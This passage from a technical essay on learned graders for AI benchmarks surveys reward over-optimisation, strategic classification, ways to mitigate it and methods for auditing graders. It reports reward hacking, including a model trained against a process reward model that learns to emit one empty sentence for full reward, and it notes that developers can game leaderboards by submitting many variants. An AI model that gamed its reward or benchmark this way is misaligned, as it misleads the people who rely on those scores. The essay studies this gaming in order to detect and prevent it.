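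This experiment used no human labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a model. Even so, the ceiling they found suggests that labelling more examples of the same kind would not, on its own, give a benchmark much protection.

### Two process reward models under attack

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models for mathematics from two open families, Skywork (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion).

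They first had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench, a dataset in which people have marked the first mistake, and check the edits. People then reviewed the cases in which the score changed most. A good grader's score should stay the same when only the wording changes and fall when the reasoning no longer fits the question. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter graders, which score from 0 to 1.

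| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording had little effect on either grader's scores, whereas the process reward models that Zheng and colleagues studied gave higher scores to wordier steps. But both graders also gave high scores to many solutions that no longer made sense. Skywork, for example, lowered its score by only 0.15 on average when a solution included an unfounded assumption.

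The paper's text and table contradict each other on solutions paired with the wrong question. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with most score changes near −0.8, while Qwen mostly misses them. In the table, however, Qwen has the larger average drop. Skywork's changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. A figure caption also describes Qwen as missing the unfounded assumptions, although its average drop for them was 0.78.

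Some of the small drops may not be failures. ProcessBench includes faulty solutions, and a solution that already scores close to zero cannot drop much further. An added assumption may also be harmless if the later steps never use it.

Tiwari and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using the grader's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistake for the grader to detect.

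To find out what the Skywork grader had been rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the model's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the score to 0.472, so 0.169 of the gain, or 43%, came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it could come from content that the grader overrates, such as elaborate steps that lead nowhere, rather than from better reasoning.

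The 43% figure also lacks a control. Rewording lowered ordinary solutions' scores by only 0.02, but that test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader, not the smaller one used in training. If the smaller grader is more sensitive to wording, some of the drop is not due to gaming. Rewording the untrained model's solutions would have shown whether it is.

In a separate test, an automated search found text that sharply raised the smallest grader's scores for faulty solutions, but it had little success against the two larger graders.

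The training experiment was small, and the problems were very hard for a model of this size. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. Tiwari and colleagues didn't report a run that rewarded correct answers instead, so we can't rule out that accuracy would have stayed low under any reward. The experiment shows that the grade can rise a lot without accuracy improving, but not that a better grader would have made the model good at maths.

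Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a larger study, *Stop Summation*. They trained Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model built from PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. When the reward for a solution was the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at around training step 25. The grader gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that attempted one, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. Using the lowest step score instead delayed gaming until about training step 270, when the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the grader's score kept rising. Every run that relied on the grader alone ended in gaming, and some models learned to write irrelevant or empty responses.

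More capable models may find a grader's weaknesses faster, contrary to what Gao and colleagues saw in 2022. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used the lowest-score method with a conventionally trained grader. Training collapsed after several hundred steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and after fewer than 50 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Respondents who adapt to a published rule

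People adapt to graders too. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). The Contestant sees *f* and may change his features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2 to him, so he makes the change if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict to match the true classification of the original *x*, so its payoff is

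Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

where *h* is the true classifier and Δ(*x*) is what the Contestant submits.

Their example is a school that uses the number of books in an applicant's home to predict success. Suppose applicants with at least 100 books at home do succeed, each extra book costs 0.05, and families will pay less than 2 to get in. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, families with 61 to 99 books can buy enough to pass. If it publishes a cut-off of 139, a family with 100 books can reach it for 1.95, but a family with 99 would have to pay 2, so it won't try. The school now makes no mistakes, although some deserving families have to buy up to 39 books just to get in.

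When costs have a simple form, as they do here, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal classifier. For arbitrary costs, finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable in general. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) extends the game to many rounds, in which the classifier's owner learns from how people respond.

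The model implies that a benchmark's grader should give less weight to features that are easy to fake, such as polish and length, than their accuracy on ordinary text would justify. A stricter threshold helps only if it is harder for weak models to reach than for strong ones. Once a developer has trained a model to write polished text, each additional polished response takes almost no extra effort, so raising the standard of polish would exclude hardly any models.

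The game is too pessimistic in assuming that the Contestant's changes never make him more deserving. Training against a grader can improve a model's reasoning, as the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves shows.

### Tying the reward to a checked answer

One remedy is to give the process reward only when the final answer is correct. The model that wrote a single empty sentence would then have received no reward. A model can still game the grader when its answer is correct, and it can still be rewarded for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists as a common form of gaming.

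The best available evidence concerns a slightly different rule. Cheng and colleagues added together the process reward and a reward for correct answers, with neither depending on the other. They supplied answers for only a tenth of the problems, about 800, and training was as stable as when they rewarded only correct answers. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average accuracy on five tests.

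| Reward | Published average | Average recomputed from the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Process reward only | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Both | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The advantage of combining the rewards is less certain than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. These scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test has 40 questions, so the gain is about nine questions. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best of several copies saved during each run, a mild form of selecting the best of many variants. On the two other models they trained, the combined reward beat both alternatives by 2 to 4 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller.

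Checking the final answer doesn't always keep training stable. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward, one run collapsed at step 365, within five steps of the first long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer check passed these responses, and the process reward model didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

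*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives further evidence for checking answers, using questions about charts. When the reward depended only on a response's format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Rewards that took the answer into account produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

None of this protection is available for cases like Lucas's, where it is most needed, because those cases have no answer key.

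### Using several graders

Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining graders that have different weaknesses. In the earlier example, where quality and error vary equally, averaging two graders with unrelated errors would raise the true quality of the best of 100 responses from 1.8 to 2.0, or to only 1.9 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Taking the lower of the two scores could help more against an extreme failure, since both graders would have to score the response too highly.

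Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which combining graders reduced over-optimisation, though the title of one cited paper says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Graders built from the same model or the same labels are likely to share errors, so combining them offers less protection than combining independent graders. Tiwari and colleagues didn't use one grader to score the outputs of a model trained against the other, which would have shown how much the two graders' weaknesses overlap.

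### Retraining the grader along the way

A developer can also retrain the grader on the model's latest responses, so that it learns to reject whatever it had been overrating. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning formula. If optimisation covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new grader for each round, the final gold score rises by

*βd* ln *k*

With *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and *d* = 4, a single grader gives a gold score of 1.2, and four graders used in turn give 4.0. The estimate assumes that every new grader is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Neither assumption was tested, and the formula must fail for very short rounds. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

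Labelling new steps in every round would be very expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this with a method called PRIME, which needs to know only whether each final answer is correct. Their grader is itself a language model, and its score for a response *y* is

*r*(*y*) = *β* ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*))

where *π* and *π*₀ are, as in the DPO loss, the probabilities that the grader and a fixed reference model would write *y*. (This *β* is a scaling constant, unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' curves.) The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the same formula also gives a score for each token. After every batch of responses, PRIME adjusts the grader so that correct solutions score higher than incorrect ones, and then uses the updated scores to train the model.

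Cui and colleagues report that PRIME trained models 2.5 times as efficiently as rewarding correct answers alone, and that those models did 6.9% better on hard mathematics problems. They consider the continual updates to the grader essential to this result. But PRIME also rewards correct answers directly, which by itself limits gaming. Its grader also learns only from final answers, so it may come to favour bad reasoning that tends to reach correct ones. Applying the method to moral reasoning would require people to judge new responses throughout training.

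Retraining the grader suits developers training a model better than those running a benchmark, who would have to regrade old responses after every change.

### Keeping the grader private

If developers can't run the benchmark's grader, they can't train on its scores directly. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a classifier secret is not a robust defence, because details can leak and outsiders can often learn how it works from its decisions. They accept that some applications may need secrecy.

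Each score a leaderboard returns reveals a little about its grader, and a developer who submits many variants can keep the one that scores highest without knowing anything else about the grader. Limiting the number of submissions and publishing only one overall score for each would slow this down. The grader's training labels need protection as well as its weights, since anyone who has the labels can train a similar grader.

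Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't look for errors in a grader they can't run. A compromise is to publish one grader for developers and compute the official scores with a second, private grader built from a different model family and trained on separate labels. A model that has gamed the public grader should then gain less on the private one, although any errors the two graders share would still inflate its official score.

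## How to check a grader before relying on it

Developers can compare a grader's verdicts with human labels, known answers, or deliberately planted errors. Responses like those about Lucas have no known answers, so people have to label them, and people disagree. Checking against known answers takes little effort but shows only whether the conclusion is right. A tester who plants errors knows exactly what the grader should catch, but models may make mistakes the tester didn't think of.

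### What annotator disagreement hides

Suppose two people label the same reasoning chains as good or bad, and each independently mislabels 10% of them. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Agreement above 90% would be a warning sign, because the grader would have to reproduce some of an annotator's mistakes to reach it.

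The same reasoning works backwards. If two annotators agree on a share *A* of the chains, each is right on a share

*a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

AMAeval's alpha of about 0.70 on its deductive task corresponds to roughly 85% agreement between annotators if the labels are balanced. Each label would then be right about 92% of the time. At that rate, the classifier's measured accuracy of 75% would mean a true accuracy of about 80%, so noisy labels explain only part of its errors.

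This calculation assumes that every chain has a correct label and that annotators' mistakes are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful for moral reasoning, where careful people can disagree or share the same prejudice.

### Tests with known answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench*, a test that doesn't depend on human taste. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right response with a wrong one. One model wrote both responses in each pair, as in Singh and colleagues' training data. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Judges see each pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as wrong.

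| Grader | All pairs | Coding pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to answer the question itself first | 56.6% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same prompt | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort, same prompt | 80.9% | 100% |
| JudgeLM-33B (trained judge) | 35.7% | 19.1% |
| Skywork 70B (trained judge) | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| Skywork 27B (trained, score only) | 64.3% | 50.0% |

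Guessing would score only 25% under this rule, so GPT-4o's 50.9% is well above chance, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing. Score-only graders score each response separately, so order can't affect them, and guessing would score 50%. Skywork's tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore less impressive than it looks. On coding, four of the five score-only graders got exactly 50%.

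These models are now old, but two findings still matter when choosing a judge. Models were about as good at judging answers as at answering the questions (GPT-4o scored 56.6% at judging and 54.6% at answering). Claude's judging accuracy also fell from 64.3% to 44.8% on 270 new pairs it had written itself, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A judge may be especially poor at spotting mistakes it would make itself.

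*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers, which also receive a reference answer. QwQ-32B answered 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and annotators labelled whether each answer matched the reference. Agreement between annotators was 0.88–0.92. Each verifier received either the extracted final answer or the whole response, which averaged about 4,550 tokens, and its output was limited to either 8 or 4,000 tokens.

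The xVerify graders were 95–98% accurate on their developers' own test sets. Here, the best version was 89.1% accurate when it received only the final answer and 91.0% accurate when it received the whole response (83.0% in mathematics). Qwen3-14B, a general model, reached 91.1% when it could write up to 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 8 tokens, it never reached a verdict on whole responses because it writes out its reasoning first. A developer comparing the graders under the short limit would wrongly conclude that the general model was useless.

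Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are more accurate, while general models recognise more of the correct answers. The evidence for the second claim is shaky. In their results, the five recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between the two output limits. Qwen 2.5 7B's recall in mathematics also falls from 92.0% to 47.5% under the longer limit while its accuracy stays at 78%, even though it gives a one-word verdict under both limits.

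A grader's accuracy also needs a baseline. The published recall figures are consistent with a physics set in which 876 of roughly 1,000 answers were correct. On such a set, a verifier that accepted every answer would be about 88% accurate, slightly above the 86.7% that Qwen 2.5 7B scored.

### Finding the first wrong step

Neither of these tests would detect a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open models. The grader has to identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none. Later steps don't count, because a step that follows correctly from a mistake is hard to call right or wrong.

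*ProcessBench* scores a grader by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. It calls this score F1, though F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A grader that never reports an error scores 0, and one that is 90% accurate on correct solutions and 50% accurate on faulty ones scores 64%.

Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. For about 30% of the solutions, no three of the five gave the same label, and the team discarded those. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable but the test easier. If a grader is right on 90% of the agreed solutions and would be right on 60% of the contested ones, its accuracy on the full set would be 81%.

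The labels also show how unreliable answer matching becomes on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% had a faulty step on GSM8K, a set of school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets.

Math-Shepherd's grader, which learned from rollouts, averaged 31.5%, while the grader Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human step labels averaged 56.5%. A better starting model could explain part of that gap, though Skywork's 7B grader started from the same family of mathematics models as Zheng and colleagues' grader and averaged 42.1%. Among prompted judges, GPT-4o averaged 61.9% and o1-mini 87.9%.

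Developers of step graders still use the test. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader with a large additional set of step labels scored best, and one trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

### Grading proofs on a scale from 0 to 7

Many proof problems resemble moral reasoning in having no final answer to match. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces *ProofBench*, a set of 145 competition problems and 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five experts graded the solutions from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts found about 85% of the schemes reasonable.

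The team then varied what they gave a prompted judge besides the problem and the proof. The table shows the results for o3, their best judge. The last row is ProofGrader, which takes the median of five runs.

| What o3 received | Average error, in points | Within one point of the experts | Average over- or underscoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
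| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7% | +0.01 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, and repeating the grading added little. "Within one point" is a lenient measure because most of the proofs were poor. A grader that gave every proof a 1 would be within one point of the experts 63% of the time, more often than o3 without help. The average error is more informative, since that grader would be off by 2.15 points on average.

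Part of the gain comes from using the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its accuracy fell. A rubric therefore helps a grader judge the proof, but it also shows the grader how these particular experts awarded points.

The extra material also seems to reduce fluency bias. In the 20 cases where o3's grades with and without it differed most, 80% of the proofs were well presented but had a basic logical error. One of these proofs got 7 points without the material and 1 point with it.

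### Newer models and planted errors

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test with planted errors. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, an American mathematics olympiad, and altered them in ways that should lose a chosen number of points. Two experts then graded the resulting 48 solutions.

The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises the square of the difference between grades, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and without them the best model reached 0.53.

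This is a poor result for the models. The damaged proofs began as copies of the reference, so a judge that had the reference could find many of the errors by comparing the two texts. But 48 solutions to six problems are too few to distinguish a kappa of 0.66 from one of 0.76 with much confidence.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried a new grading method, MABGrader. The model writes a defence of each grade from 0 to 7, then scores how fair each defence is, returning more often to the grades that look promising. Compared with a majority vote over 16 runs of ProofGrader's prompt, MABGrader raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. Kappa stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models they tried.

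Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- *QEDBench* (2026) used seven judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on university-level proofs, and reports that standard prompted judging correlates poorly with experts.
- *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) combined specialised prompts and brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs. The prompts raised smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%.
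- *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut wrong acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. Wrong rejections rose, and overall agreement with people did not improve.

A stricter threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections, so a developer who reported only wrong acceptances would mistake this trade-off for progress. The proof results probably overestimate how well a grader would do on moral reasoning, since experts agree more about proofs than about whether compassion implies a duty.

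### The perturbation test

To find out what misleads a grader, a developer can use a perturbation test, which changes one thing in a response and grades it again. Tiwari and colleagues did this for mathematics, and the same procedure works on a short moral argument:

> The precept is to follow a competent patient's decisions about treatment. Lucas's patient is competent and has decided to stop treatment. Lucas continues it. He therefore violates the precept.

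The argument is valid. The table gives made-up scores from a grader that accepts anything at 0.5 or above. It gave the original 0.84.

| Edit | New wording | Right verdict | Score | Verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword | "Lucas carries on with it" | Accept | 0.83 | Yes |
| Change the name | "Amina" for "Lucas" | Accept | 0.84 | Yes |
| Pad | Adds "Such decisions are never easy and deserve careful thought." | Accept | 0.93 | Yes |
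| Roughen | "he keeps treating so thats a violation" | Accept | 0.46 | No |
| Reverse the conclusion | "He therefore satisfies the precept" | Reject | 0.12 | Yes |
| Replace a reason | "Lucas has a busy week" for "Lucas continues it" | Reject | 0.33 | Yes |
| Remove a premise | Deletes "is competent and" | Reject | 0.79 | No |
| Swap the precept | "The precept is to tell patients the truth" | Reject | 0.71 | No |

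This grader detects a reversed conclusion but not a missing premise or an irrelevant precept. It also gives rough writing lower scores. Padding adds 0.09 to the score, which doesn't change the verdict but would raise the result on a benchmark that averages scores.

Testing an edit on one argument shows little, so the developer should apply each edit to many arguments and report its pass rate separately. With 100 arguments, a pass rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. For edits that should lower the grade, the developer should start with arguments that the grader accepts. The developer should also polish and pad some bad arguments to see whether the grader then accepts them.

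People who don't know what was changed should confirm the right verdict for each edited version. Some might accept the argument with "is competent and" removed because they assume the patient is competent. If they accept it, that edit is a poor test of the grader.

A grader can judge all these edits correctly and still miss mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Training a small model against the grader can uncover some of them. The developer needs the evaluated models' own responses to measure the grader's error rates on a leaderboard.

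### The audit sample

A grader's errors can differ between the models it grades, so the developer should draw a separate audit sample from each model's responses. In *ProofBench*, for example, Ma and colleagues compared three judges' errors model by model, and each judge's average error was largest on proofs that the judge's own model had written.

Annotators should not see the model's name or the grader's verdict, since either could sway them. Two annotators should label at least some of the same responses so that the developer can measure their agreement.

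When the grader changes, the developer can run the new version on the same labelled responses and calculate its error rates without new labels. This works only if the labels aren't used to train the grader. A developer who also uses these responses to choose between versions needs a new labelled sample to calculate the published error rates.

The size depends on the precision required. To pin specificity (Sp) down to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the number of bad responses needed is about

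*m* = 1.96² × Sp × (1 − Sp) / 0.05²

Estimating a specificity of 0.7 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323, bad responses. Specificity is measured only on bad responses, so the total number of labels needed depends on how often the model is wrong.

| Specificity | Bad responses needed | Total labels if 40% are bad | Total labels if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
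| 0.5 | 385 | 963 | 3,850 |
| 0.7 | 323 | 808 | 3,230 |
| 0.8 | 246 | 615 | 2,460 |
| 0.9 | 139 | 348 | 1,390 |

Better models therefore take more work to audit. Most of the bad responses should be among those the grader rejected, but a sample of only those would contain none of the bad responses it wrongly accepted, so the grader's measured specificity would be 100%. Developers can sample accepted and rejected responses separately, as long as they weight each group by its true share of all responses.

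At 808 labels per model, auditing AMAeval's 18 models would take about 14,500 labels for each task. A margin of 10 points requires a quarter as many, or about 200 per model. That margin is too wide to describe the grader's specificity well, but 200 labels may be enough to correct a model's average score with PPI++, which doesn't estimate specificity.

### Benchmarks that need no learned grader

Some reasoning tasks don't need a trained classifier because a program can check the answers. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for 44 tasks, including sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi. For puzzles with several solutions, a solver lists all of them and the benchmark accepts any one. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2% on the hardest group of tasks. A program still has to extract the answer from the model's text, and the check doesn't cover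 the reasoning that led to the answer.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to everyday argument. It tests defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, Lucas's patient asks to stop treatment, so Lucas should stop it. A report that the patient is delirious defeats that argument. If a second examination shows that the report was mistaken, the original argument stands again.

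*ArgGYM* represents such arguments as formal rules, along with preferences that decide which argument wins a conflict. A program called an argumentation engine works out which claims stand. The benchmark has 1,440 items across twelve tasks. In some tasks, the model predicts which claims stand. In others, it changes the rules so that a given claim stands or falls, and the engine applies the changes and accepts any that work, so nobody has to list the correct answers in advance.

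Even an engine can contain mistakes, so Deveci and colleagues compared theirs with a separately written one. Apart from a difference in how they identify duplicate rules, the two engines agreed on all 11,400 sets of rules they checked, which is much closer agreement than any learned grader achieves. Rescoring with the second engine changed no overall score by more than 0.1 points.

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the items completely, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0% and Qwen3.5-27B 39.3%. The team did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with the engine's verdicts as the reward, which raised its success on unseen items from 20.4% to 53.3%. An answer's style can't affect the engine's verdict, so this gain is real on these tasks. It transferred only partly to tests in ordinary language, where scores on five defeasible reasoning benchmarks changed by between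 −0.3 and +2.0 points.

The engine takes the rules and preferences as given. No solver can decide whether sanctity of life implies a duty to keep treating, or whether compassion outweighs it, and these are the difficult questions in a real dilemma. These programs also can't judge whether an analogy is apt, whether evidence is strong enough for a conclusion, or whether an argument in ordinary prose omits something important.

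To help test a learned grader, a developer could turn *ArgGYM* items into prose, write valid and invalid arguments about them, and use the engine to check each conclusion. People would have to check that the prose matches the rules. This would test the deductive half of AMAeval's task without relying on anyone's moral opinion, but it wouldn't test the step from a value to a precept.

### What a paper should report about its grader

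A paper that introduces a benchmark with a learned grader should give readers enough detail to repeat the grading and estimate its errors:

- the grader's exact version, starting model, training data, input template, output limit and acceptance threshold
- who labelled the data, how well they agreed, and how many contested items the developers discarded
- sensitivity and specificity for each evaluated model, with intervals and the number of good and bad responses behind them
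- how the developers drew the audit sample, and whether annotators could see the model's name or the grader's verdict
- the score of a trivial grader, such as one that accepts everything
- the pass rate for each edit in a perturbation test
- how often the grader changes its verdict when it grades the same response twice
- results from a second grader, built from another model family, if any evaluated model is related to the first

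The developers should publish the evaluated models' responses and at least some of the audit labels, so that other researchers can test new graders on them. They should keep the remaining labels private for later audits. If they can't afford to audit every model, they should start with the top-ranked models whose scores are closest, because small grading errors are most likely to change their order.
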